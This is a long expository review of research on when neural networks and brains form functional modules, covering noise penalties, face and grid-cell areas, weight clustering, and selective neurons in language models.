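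A small linear example shows why weight decay does not favour modules. A network that must output a and b can carry them in separate neurons, or carry (a + b)/√2 in one neuron and (a − b)/√2 in the other and unmix them at the output. The squared output weights add up to 2 either way, so weight decay penalises both equally. With Poisson noise (α = 1), the added error is proportional to |a| + |b| for the separate neurons and (|a + b| + |a − b|)/√2 for the mixed ones. If a = 1 and b = 0, these values are 1 and 1.41. If a and b are both 1, they are 2 and 1.41. Separate neurons therefore add less error when the quantities rarely occur together. Consistent with this, Qian and colleagues found modules in a linear network when only one input was active at a time.

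With α = 2, both arrangements had the same wiring cost, a² + b², and linear networks did not become modular. Networks with nonlinear neurons did become modular, under either kind of noise. Qian and colleagues could not derive the nonlinear result exactly, so the evidence for it comes from simulations.

Noise also makes learning slower and less accurate, so they replaced it with a penalty that has the same form and involves no randomness:

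penalty = sum over all layers and connections of (weight)² × (activation of the sending neuron)².

The penalty is high for strong connections from active neurons and zero for any connection from a silent neuron. Training with this penalty produced the same four groups. Weight decay did not, and neither did a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which removed many connections but left no modules. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did produce modules, because the disturbance from losing a neuron grows with its activity.

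The penalty also gave some control over where mixing occurred. When the task required the network to combine two of the inputs before applying the four functions, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When the combination had to come after the functions, the mixing moved to the last layer. Someone who knew the task and the penalty could reasonably have predicted this pattern, since mixing adds error wherever it occurs.

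#### Robustness and new combinations

Networks trained with the penalty were more robust to noise than networks trained with weight decay, provided they had enough training data. The improvement and the modules appeared at about the same amount of data. In a mixed network, contributions from irrelevant inputs have to cancel exactly, and noise disturbs the cancellation. However, Qian and colleagues derived the penalty from the damage that noise does, so it could also improve robustness in other ways.

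The gains in generalisation come from different experiments, on networks with modules built in beforehand. One task was to compute a bell-shaped function of two inputs, the exponential of a sum of two quadratic functions, one for each input. The networks were trained only on points where the inputs had the same sign, then tested on points where the signs differed. A network with a separate first stage for each input did almost equally well on both sets, while fully connected networks did much worse on the new points. Each module had learned its quadratic function, up to a constant multiple and an added constant. In a related set of tests, though, two or three of the 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training data but failed on the new points.

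Modules built into a network may not do their intended work, because later layers can do it instead. Qian and colleagues tested this on the task with four functions, placing three fully connected layers after the modules. When each module was one layer deep, the later layers often did part of the computation. When the modules were two or more layers deep, they learned most of the functions, and adding more layers after them made no difference. These experiments show that built-in modules can help a network learn new combinations, but they don't show that modules formed during training also help.

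### Whether large models face these pressures

The experiments support the prediction that a small network will usually become modular, with modules that often match the parts of the task, if the task divides cleanly and the network is subject to a suitable cost or noise. Whether this applies to a large language model depends on whether its training includes similar conditions, which can only be inferred here because the experiments did not involve such models.

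Transformer training seems to lack a connection cost. A transformer's components can all read from the residual stream, and on ordinary hardware a weight of zero takes as much computation as any other. Weight decay is the nearest common equivalent, but it produced no modules in the noise experiments. Dropout might produce them, but developers of large language models often leave it out. The goal does not alternate either. Each training step averages the error over many texts on different subjects, so the network never has to give up one task for another. The 2022 group wondered whether the random choice of examples at each step might act like a changing goal, which remains possible.

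Limited data may be another obstacle. To discover that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples that are nearly alike in all other respects. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of independent parts of the task and m is the number of examples that one part would need alone. With m = 10, a task with four parts needs about 40,000 examples and a task with ten needs about 100 billion. A learner that knew the division beforehand could learn from about ten. The estimate assumes a learner with no other clues to the structure, so it may be too pessimistic for language. Even so, it makes it risky to assume that modules will form just because a task has parts.

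Han and colleagues still found functional modules in six language models, so either ordinary training supplies one of these pressures in a form that nobody has recognised, or the list of causes is incomplete. Predicting where the boundaries between modules will fall is even harder, because in every successful case above the experimenters had built the task out of known parts, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for predicting text.

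## Brain areas and the theories that explain them

The human brain is the most obvious source of ideas about which parts to look for in an artificial network. Neuroscientists have found areas that respond mainly to faces, places or written words, and an AI system might develop counterparts. But these areas help with prediction only if the reasons brains have them also apply to machines. This raises the question of whether anyone could have used such reasons to predict the areas before they were found.

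### Fodor's modules and the face area

The best-known theory of mental modules predates most of the evidence from brain imaging. In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules by nine features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists. A module deals with one kind of input, operates automatically, works fast and produces simple outputs, while the rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It has its own neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. It is also informationally encapsulated, meaning that it cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two equal lines, one with outward-pointing arrowheads and one with inward-pointing arrowheads, still appear to differ in length after the viewer has measured them.

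Fodor expected to find modules in perception and language, but not in reasoning or planning. This predicts how the mind is divided, but only coarsely. His nine features of modules don't imply, for example, that there will be a module for faces but not for chairs.

In the 1990s, Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues found an area on the underside of the brain that responds much more to faces than to other objects. The face area has some features of Fodor's modules, such as a preferred kind of input and a regular location. But comparing its responses to faces and objects in a brain scan cannot establish that it is encapsulated, meaning that a person's other knowledge has no effect on how it works. *Modularity in cognition* (2006) proposes defining modules by functional specialisation instead. This definition is also more practical for a transformer, where encapsulation in Fodor's strict sense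 seems unlikely because every component can read the residual stream.

Researchers found most of the known visual areas by deliberately looking for them, according to MIT News. In that sense they made predictions, since a search for a face area could have failed. But they chose the categories one at a time, and Kanwisher has pointed out that this limits what anyone can find.

Researchers split brain responses to thousands of photographs into a few recurring patterns, without starting from a list of categories, and unexpectedly found that one pattern followed how prominent food was in the picture. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, identified two food areas that appeared consistently across eight people. However, Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) note in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* that all three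 papers reporting such areas used the same set of brain scans.

Researchers can also agree that an area exists but disagree about what it represents, so the label may be wrong. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues that the areas respond to food as something to pick up and use, like a tool. The photographs included scissors and cutlery, yet none of the three papers reported an area for tools.

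### Consistent areas and reassigned ones

Nearly every healthy human brain has the same broad set of specialised areas. Han and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that specialisation may be important for intelligence, and contrast it with features that vary harmlessly. For example, most people process language mainly on the left side of the brain, but some use the right with no apparent loss of ability. People who have had one hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy can develop close to normal abilities with the other.

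However, consistency across people is weak evidence about what a task requires, because people also share most of their genes and develop in similar ways. For example, nearly everyone's heart lies slightly to the left, but it would pump just as well on the right.

Cases in which an area has taken on a new function are more informative. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. Magnetic pulses that disrupt its activity cause reading errors, so the area contributes to the task. Its usual function therefore depends on its input as well as its location.

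Reading is an even clearer case. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so evolution cannot have prepared an area for it. Yet literate adults have an area that responds to written words, in roughly the same place on the left side of the brain. Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The brain connections measured at five predicted where the reading area would later appear. Knowing the task of reading would not have been enough to predict that location.

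### How modular the brain is

Neuroscientists also disagree about how far these divisions go. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, describe the brain as modular in structure and function, but add that recent evidence has raised questions about the extent of both. One dispute is whether a single area contains separate groups of neurons for separate jobs, or neurons with mixed selectivity.

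*When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) uses artificial networks to examine when such groups form within an area. Separate groups emerged to support complex behaviour, such as following different rules in different contexts, only if the input was low-dimensional, meaning that it varied in only a few independent ways. They emerged without anatomical constraints. The dependence on input could explain why experiments on different areas or tasks give conflicting answers. It also means an investigator can learn something about a network's likely structure by measuring the dimensionality of its input before inspecting the network.

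Even the face area is disputed. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* examines whether the equivalent areas in macaques use mechanisms specific to faces or mechanisms that serve all objects. The face cells first used a general code, then switched together within a fraction of a second to one specific to faces. If an area can change from general-purpose to specialised this quickly, a measurement that averages over time may be misleading about whether the area is a module.

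### The cost of activity

Some pressures towards specialisation come from brain tissue itself. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, much of it on active neurons. It can save energy by using a sparse code, in which most neurons are quiet at any given moment. Giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to achieve this, since the neurons for other tasks can stay inactive. This pressure is separate from the pressure to limit wiring, which applies even to connections that carry no signal.

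Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned the idea into exact conditions for modularity. They considered networks that save energy and whose neurons, like real ones, cannot have a negative firing rate. A neuron may therefore need a baseline rate to keep it from going negative, and a higher baseline uses more energy. In a simplified example, suppose two quantities, a and b, each vary between −1 and 1. A neuron that carries only a needs a baseline of 1. One that carries a + b needs a baseline of 2 if both quantities can reach −1 together. But if b is always high when a is low, so that their sum never falls below −0.5, a baseline of 0.5 is enough, and mixing the two can save energy.

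The theory therefore predicts separate neurons when the extremes of the two quantities can occur together, even if the quantities are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues tested predictions from it in several kinds of trained network. They also used it to explain why neurons in some rodent recordings mixed information about place and reward, while other recordings showed separate neurons for each. The recordings already existed, but researchers could in principle make the same calculation before an experiment.

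Training a language model does not penalise the number of active neurons, and running one takes about the same energy however many are active. Since Han and colleagues still found functional modules in language models, energy use cannot be the only cause of specialisation. It may still explain some of the specialisation in brains, and if so, there is no reason to expect some of the brain's specialised areas to have counterparts in a language model.

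### A prediction that came before the recordings

Neuroscientists predicted one set of modules before finding it. Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires whenever an animal reaches one of many places that form a triangular lattice. Grid cells help the animal track its position from its own movements, which is called path integration. In the leading models, neurons lie on a sheet and each inhibits the others within a certain distance. Activity settles into evenly spaced bumps, and this pattern slides across the sheet as the animal moves, so each neuron fires whenever a bump passes over it.

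A sheet of this kind can support only one grid spacing. If one end of the pattern slid twice as far as the other with each step the animal took, the pattern would break apart. But the spacing of real grid cells ranges from 20 or 30 centimetres to several metres. Theorists therefore predicted several separate networks, as *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* recounts.

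*Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) describes the test. Researchers recorded nearly 1,000 cells from 15 rats, and in every animal the spacing increased in steps instead of gradually. Most of the data fell into three or four groups, which suggests there are fewer than ten in total. When the researchers squeezed a familiar square box into a rectangle, the cells with the smallest spacing kept their pattern while those with larger spacings rescaled, so the groups can respond independently.

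In *Complete coverage of space favors modularity of the grid system* (2016), a grid module is a group of cells whose firing patterns have the same spacing. The paper cautions that this is different from a cluster in a wiring diagram, and the modules overlap considerably in the tissue. The prediction was therefore that functional modules would exist, each with its own spacing. It did not specify how many there would be or how their spacings would compare.

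### From a smooth gradient to separate modules

The steps may come from a property of the cells that also changes in steps, perhaps because different genes are active in each module, but a gradual change can have the same effect. Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, simulated a series of sheets in which the distance of inhibition increased smoothly from one end of the region to the other. The spacing also increased smoothly when the sheets did not interact, but when excitatory connections linked them, they formed discrete modules with a roughly constant ratio between successive spacings.

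*Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) proposed a more general mechanism, called peak selection. Patterns with different spacings compete, and the connections between nearby neurons determine which one wins. Some of these connections are the same throughout the region and favour several distinct frequencies (numbers of bumps per unit of length). Others change gradually along the region and favour frequencies near a single value, which shifts as the connections change. At each point, the winner is the frequency that the two sets of connections together favour most.

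Suppose the fixed connections favour 2, 3 and 4 bumps per unit of length equally, while the value favoured by the other connections falls smoothly from 4 to 2 along the region. The winning frequency is the one nearest that value, so it is 4 until the value reaches 3.5, then 3 until it reaches 2.5, and then 2. This produces three modules with sharp boundaries, although no property of the cells changes sharply. Stretching the whole region would lengthen each module without adding new ones. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* reports the same property of the full model, which might let a mouse and a human use the same rule.

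The theory also predicts the ratios between successive spacings. Spacing is the inverse of frequency, so if the favoured frequencies rise in equal steps, these ratios should be close to those of neighbouring whole numbers. In the example they are 4:3 and 3:2, so if the smallest spacing is 30 centimetres, the others are 40 and 60. A constant ratio of √2 would give 30, 42.4 and 60.

The average ratio in the recordings that Moser and colleagues describe is 1.42, or about √2. This fits a constant ratio, but it also fits ratios of 4:3 and 3:2, which average about 1.42. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would have to measure the middle spacing accurately enough to detect a difference of 2.4 centimetres. Khona and colleagues report a close match between their predicted ratios and the available recordings. In their review of the field, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*,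 Dorrell and Whittington (2026) agree that the ratios appear to match well. They also doubt whether the data support a constant ratio at all, partly because recording several modules at once is difficult.

Peak selection matches spacings that others had already measured, which is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction. The theory also makes a new prediction, that there may be no gene or other intrinsic property of the cells that changes abruptly where the spacing does. If biologists found such a change at every boundary, peak selection would lose much of its appeal.

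#### Whether navigation requires grid modules

Peak selection explains how modules could form as the brain grows, whether or not they are useful. Some evidence suggests that they form without practice. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites recordings from ten-day-old rat pups, which had not yet opened their eyes or begun to explore. The pups already showed the activity pattern characteristic of grid cells, in up to three modules.

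Evolution might still have favoured this programme because the modules help with navigation. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that several modules are the best design when the animal must perform path integration, its neurons are scarce and cannot fire at negative rates, and the rest of its brain can decode combinations of active cells. If the animal has more neurons than positions to distinguish, the best design gives each position its own cells and has no grid modules, so the need for path integration is not enough by itself to favour modules.

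Artificial networks trained on path integration can also solve it in more than one way. Some standard designs develop cells that look like grid cells, but these networks can track position without them, using other cells that respond to bands of space. The grid-like cells appear because researchers chose a training objective that rewards that kind of pattern. Finding a familiar type of brain cell in a network therefore doesn't show that it does the same job there.

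### Faces and objects in a trained network

The task explanation for the face area is easier to test because researchers can train a network on the task without the genes or the tissue. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained one image-recognition network to recognise individual faces, another to name objects, and a third to do both tasks using the same layers.

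The face network and the object network each did poorly at the other's task, so the features that suit one task do not suit the other. The third network's design did not require it to separate the tasks, so it could have used every unit for both. To test this, Dobs and colleagues silenced the units that mattered most for one task and measured the damage to each. Silencing the face units mainly harmed face recognition, and silencing the object units mainly harmed object recognition. This double dissociation was clearer in the later layers.

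The researchers then repeated the experiment with other visual categories in place of faces, and these also separated from objects, to varying degrees. The study gives no rule for predicting how far a new category will separate. The two tasks also differed in more than their subject. One required the network to distinguish members of a single category, while the other required it to distinguish between categories and used images from a different collection. Either difference could have contributed to the split.

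The damage test matters because a preference for faces can arise without any training. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of an image-recognition network and still found units that responded selectively to faces. A researcher who looked only at responses could wrongly conclude that training on the task had produced a preference that the architecture can produce on its own.

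Later work has given the task explanation more support. People often see faces in clouds and the fronts of cars. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found a human-like version of this effect in networks optimised to recognise both faces and objects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* instead uses networks trained only to reproduce the activity of particular brain areas. The network based on the face area identified faces better than the networks based on other areas and a network trained on a recognition task. Its features could be useful for many kinds of image and still be especially good for faces.

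### Which findings carry over to AI

An area that appears in every brain may reflect the task, the tissue or the developmental programme. Only the task gives a reason to expect the same division in an AI system, and only if the system learned that task under similar limits. The work on faces meets these conditions better than most, so it is reasonable to predict that a network trained to recognise both faces and objects will have separate functional modules for them. The brain gives much less basis for predicting how complete the separation will be, or which units will lie on each side.

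Predictions about where modules will form transfer worst to AI systems. Peak selection requires neurons that interact with their neighbours and a gradient along a strip of tissue, but the neurons within one layer of a transformer have no neighbours. Shuffling their order, together with their connections, would leave the network's outputs unchanged. Before training, a transformer also has no counterpart to the wiring that predicted where children's reading areas would appear, because its weights start out random.

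## Clusters in the weights of trained networks

The theories so far all begin with a reason to expect modules. Researchers can also start with a trained network, look for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other, and then ask what each group does. If the groups matched functions, an inspector could divide a network into working parts from its weights, without running it.

### How to cut a network into clusters

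Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight. They scored a division of the graph by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over clusters of (strength of links leaving the cluster) / (sum of the degrees in the cluster),

where a neuron's degree is now the total strength of its links. For the two triangles joined by one link, each triangle has one link leaving it and degrees that add up to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Moving a joining corner into the wrong group raises it to 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.7. A lower n-cut therefore means clearer clusters, whereas a lower Q means the opposite. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that goes outside it. As with a simple count of links,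 a single cluster always scores 0, so the researcher must choose the number of clusters beforehand.

Nobody can check every possible division of a thousand neurons, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem first. It gives each neuron a number instead of a cluster, and looks for the numbers that minimise

sum over links of (strength) × (difference between the two neurons' numbers)².

Giving every neuron the same number would make this zero, so the method also requires the numbers to average zero (weighted by degree) and to have a fixed spread. Strongly linked neurons then receive similar numbers. For the six corners of the triangles, the solution is 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1, or any multiple of these, and the method cuts where the sign changes.

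These numbers form an eigenvector of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian. To find k clusters, the method takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each neuron k coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

### Small image classifiers

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and photographs. Motivated by connection costs in biology, they then pruned weak connections from each network until 90% were gone. To test whether the clusters reflected more than the number and size of the remaining weights, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled version. The table gives the results for four clusters, with ten networks in each row.

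| Images | Dropout in training | Average n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 |
| Digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 |
| Photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 |

The differences are consistent in most rows, but small. Even in the most clustered group, the networks trained on images of clothing with dropout, about 43% of a cluster's link strength went outside it, compared with 50% after shuffling. Filan and colleagues called the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Five of the ten networks trained on photographs without dropout were less clustered than all of their shuffled versions.

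Dropout made the clusters clearer. A reader might expect the opposite, because dropout switches off random neurons, which should lead each neuron to rely on many others and so blur the clusters.

They also trained networks on random images with random labels. When the networks could not learn the labels, they were generally no more clustered than their shuffled versions. When the set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout became significantly clustered after pruning, to about the same degree as those trained on images of clothing. So the clusters seem to come from learning, but they can form even when the task has no meaningful parts. An inspector who finds clusters can't infer that the task divides in the same way.

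In a 2021 revision, the group used the term "clusterability" instead of "modularity". They again found that trained networks were often more clustered than other networks with the same distribution of weights, and they added training methods that made the clusters clearer with little loss of accuracy.

### Whether the clusters have functions

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested clusters in networks from digit classifiers to large photograph classifiers. They compared each cluster's neurons within a single layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. In one test, they disabled each group and measured the loss of accuracy. In another, they generated an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible, since neurons that all respond to one image probably detect related features.

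Unusually many clusters were important to the network's accuracy, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group of neurons. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, disabling a cluster found from the weights did roughly 40 to 50% more damage on average than disabling a random group. In a similar network trained on small photographs, disabling a cluster did less damage than disabling random neurons. In the large classifiers, a single image could activate the clusters found from the weights about 9 to 22% more than random groups.

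Few tests linked the clusters to particular classes of image. Disabling a cluster usually did not concentrate errors in particular classes, such as dogs or lorries, any more than disabling a random group of neurons did, and often concentrated them less. Hod and colleagues therefore recommend using clustering to choose which groups of neurons to study further. Their method does not identify what any group does.

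### Two adders where one would do

Neurons may also be the wrong thing to cluster. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that a neuron can merely carry signals for several computations, like a shared wire, while the weights perform the computations. Clustering neurons would miss Saha and colleagues' modules for a related reason, since those modules are directions of activity.

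Csordás and colleagues started from a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network and learned a mask, a list of which weights to keep. They trained the mask on one sub-task, with a penalty for every weight kept, so the surviving weights are the ones the sub-task needs. Inverting the mask removes those weights and shows what the rest of the network can still do.

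They used this method to test whether a network uses the same weights each time it performs the same operation. The network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The researchers presented the pairs separately so that the same weights could compute both sums. Yet when they removed the weights needed for the first sum from an ordinary layered network, its accuracy fell from 100% to 20% on that sum and only to 94% on the other. Removing the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, separated the two sums even more sharply.

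This is a double dissociation between two copies of one function. A researcher who had predicted a single addition module from the task would have found two, one for each set of inputs and outputs. But when addition and multiplication shared inputs and outputs, the networks used partly separate weights for them, mostly in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks duplicate functions because sharing an adder requires sending different numbers to it in the same format, and ordinary weights cannot easily redirect a signal without also transforming it.

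Using masks, Csordás and colleagues also found specialisation that the clusters had missed. In networks that classified small photographs, some weights mattered almost exclusively for a single class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. The two studies used different networks, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that an inspector who relied on clusters of neurons could overlook real specialisation.

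*Break It Down* (2023) later used masks on networks that had to combine two yes-or-no rules, such as "inside" and "in contact". It looked for a subnetwork that could apply one rule but not the other, and whose removal would leave the network able to apply the other rule. It reported evidence of such subnetworks.

### Grouping by causes or by effects

The two kinds of grouping that Lange and colleagues found to disagree both depend on what neurons do, not on the weights between them. Suppose two neurons in a digit classifier both respond to a loop at the top of the image, but one raises the score for 9 and the other lowers the score for 1. Grouping neurons by what activates them would put these two together, while grouping them by how they affect the scores would separate them.

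The study covered more than 300 networks trained on handwritten digits and used four measures of similarity between neurons, each in two versions. Two measures concerned causes (whether neurons were active on the same images and whether they reacted alike to small changes in the pixels), and the other two concerned effects on the outputs and on the error. Measures of the same kind usually agreed about which neurons belonged together, and training only slightly increased agreement between the two kinds. Much of the agreement among the effect-based measures was already present in untrained networks, so agreement between methods does not always show that training has created structure.

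Lange and colleagues wrote down four hypotheses before the experiments, and all of them turned out to be wrong to some degree:

- Dropout would lower Q. It raised Q more than anything else they tried.
- Weight decay would have little effect. It raised Q.
- A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would raise Q. The effect was surprisingly weak.
- All the measures would give similar results. They did not.

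The first failure can be explained by the effect of dropout, which barely changed the number of clusters but made the neurons within each cluster behave like near-copies, perhaps so that one could stand in for another. This may also explain the clearer clusters in Filan and colleagues' networks. A high score can therefore mean that a network has spare copies rather than separate functions. In Qian and colleagues' later work on noise, dropout did separate functions, but the task there consisted of four independent parts, so the two results are compatible.

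### Training a network to have clusters

If ordinary networks have only faint clusters, researchers can force clearer ones and see whether functions follow. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, did this by rewarding a network for high clusterability, which they defined for a layer as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

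With k clusters of equal size, chance gives about 1/k. A network trained normally on small photographs reached only 0.6 with two clusters, where chance gives 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave similar results before the researchers trained it further with the reward:

| Clusters | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

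Two of the "before" scores are slightly below chance, so the clustering algorithm cannot have found the best division. Even so, the scores suggest that no strong division existed. For the "after" scores, the researchers divided the neurons into equal blocks and let the network adapt to them during training, so the high scores did not depend on finding natural clusters.

Golechha and colleagues then switched the clusters off one at a time, and ran the network with only one cluster on. Some clusters in the photograph classifier specialised, such as one that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising lorries. But clusters in a network trained without the reward specialised just as much. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by type of question with or without the reward, and the model with the reward performed worse. Compartments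 that designers build into a network can also fail to specialise.

With only one cluster in a layer left on, the rewarded version of GPT-2, another small language model, failed on about 80% of the test samples. It is unclear whether its clusters specialised in particular samples, because the paper's main text and appendix give opposite interpretations of the same counts.

The reward did make circuits smaller. To find the circuit for each class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections from the photograph classifier until only those needed for that class remained. Without the reward, these circuits contained 61.25% more parameters on average. The deleted links between clusters cannot directly explain this difference, because they made up less than 0.4% of the network by the researchers' count. Smaller circuits would be less work to inspect, but the researchers measured them only in small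 image classifiers.

A small transformer trained on modular addition solved the task perfectly with fully separated clusters, apparently using the same algorithm as an ordinary network. This suggests that separate wiring need not produce new functions, because the reward discourages connections between blocks but doesn't encourage putting different functions in different blocks.

### Selective neurons in language models

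Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, examined three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They called a neuron selective if more than 60% of its activity across four domains came from one of them. When the domains were school subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons were selective, even though a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activity more than 85% of the time. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1% of the neurons were selective.

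Disabling the 2% of neurons most selective for a language or for code made the model much worse at predicting text in that domain and barely affected the others. On average, the probability that the model gave to the correct next piece of text fell by a factor of about 6 in the smallest model and 29 in the largest, beyond the effect of disabling random neurons. The order in which a model lists its neurons is arbitrary, so the fact that these neurons were scattered through the lists is no evidence about whether they are strongly connected to each other.

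The neurons' labels could also mislead an inspector. Disabling the "code" neurons lowered accuracy on math problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points, more than disabling the "English" neurons did in any of the models.

Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, which seems to conflict with the result for school subjects. The difference may come from how the neurons were chosen. Han and colleagues chose them by their apparent effect on the answer, while Armstrong and colleagues chose them by their activity. The measures in the digit classifiers differed in the same way.

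Armstrong and colleagues propose that separate sets of neurons form where parts of the training data already used different tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on one leaves many of the weights for the other unchanged, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their words. They offer this to explain results they already had, but it could also be used to make predictions. Two languages that share most of their tokens should separate less than two with different scripts, and a researcher could count the shared tokens before looking inside the model.

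## Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Whether an inspector finds specialised neurons can depend on the activation function, the fixed function each neuron applies to its total input. The clearest evidence comes from small networks neuroscientists use as simplified brain models. Researchers first described these networks as modular or non-modular depending on their activation function. Later work found separate functions in both kinds, but in one kind they were located in combinations of neurons rather than in individual neurons.

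### Clusters that depended on the activation function

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can remember earlier inputs. Leaving out noise, the networks in this section update their activity at each step by the rule

new activity = 0.8 × (old activity) + 0.2 × f(weighted inputs + weighted old activity + bias),

where f is the activation function.

In 2019, neuroscientists at New York University and their collaborators trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks, most of them common in experiments on animals. One task required the network to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and another, called Anti, required it to respond in the opposite direction. Other tasks required it to compare two stimuli or to remember one through a delay. A separate set of inputs indicated the current task.

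The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied between stimuli during each task. In their main networks, the neurons formed clusters, each involved in a particular group of tasks. One cluster specialised in the Anti tasks. Disabling clusters harmed performance on some groups of tasks but not others.

They then trained 256 networks with different settings, and the activation function affected the number of clusters more than anything else they varied. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or retanh had two clusters, the fewest the method could report. Softplus, which computes log(1 + eˣ), and ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, never give negative outputs and have no upper limit. Tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1, and retanh is the same except that it replaces negative outputs with zero.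 The researchers could not explain why the choice mattered so much.

When the networks learned the tasks one after another instead of together, with a technique that protected the weights most important to earlier tasks, two related tasks shared more neurons. Predicting which neurons will specialise therefore requires knowing the training schedule as well as the tasks.

### Shared steps instead of separate tasks

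Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied how activity in such networks changes over time. They trained networks on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the input is constant. The networks used a ring of fixed points to remember a direction. The stimulus moved the activity to one place on the ring, where it stayed after the stimulus ended. The networks used two separate fixed points to remember which of two categories a stimulus belonged to.

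Tasks that needed the same kind of memory used the same ring or the same pair of points. Driscoll and colleagues call these shared patterns dynamical motifs. Networks almost ten times as large, with no noise, also shared motifs between tasks, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain the sharing. The boundaries between modules therefore followed the steps that tasks had in common, and someone could have predicted many of these boundaries from a list of those steps.

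The tasks here mostly shared their inputs and outputs, so the network did not have to redirect any signals to reuse a step. This may explain why the result differs from that of Csordás and colleagues, who found two adders where one would have been enough, in a task where each sum had its own inputs and outputs.

Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether networks could combine motifs in a new task, which required remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. Networks that had already learned one task involving memory and another involving opposite responses learned the new task quickly, even though the researchers let them adjust only the weights from the input that signalled it. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction were slower and less reliable.

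In softplus networks, the motifs matched clusters of neurons. Disabling a cluster disrupted the fixed points of its motif and harmed the tasks that used that motif much more than other tasks. In tanh networks, single neurons were much less specialised, but the relationships between tasks were similar. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that these networks also had clusters, but the clusters did not line up with individual neurons.

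### Why the activation function matters

Driscoll and colleagues suggest that a network performs best if motifs that might interfere with each other use patterns of activity at right angles. Two patterns are at right angles if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding up the results gives zero. If activations can't be negative, the sum is zero only when every product is zero, so no neuron can be active in both patterns. Tanh allows negative activations, so positive and negative products can cancel. For example, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both neurons are fully active in each.

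A penalty on activity is part of the explanation, because without it a neuron could stay at a high level and vary in both directions around it. Dorrell and colleagues tested both conditions in a simplified version of the "what" and "where" task. When the two quantities varied independently, hidden neurons specialised in one of them in networks with a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, but not in networks without these constraints. Removing combinations of extreme values from the training data made the neurons mix the quantities, as the theory predicted, while removing other combinations had less effect. In a linear network, removing a single critical example changed the best design from separate neurons to mixed ones.

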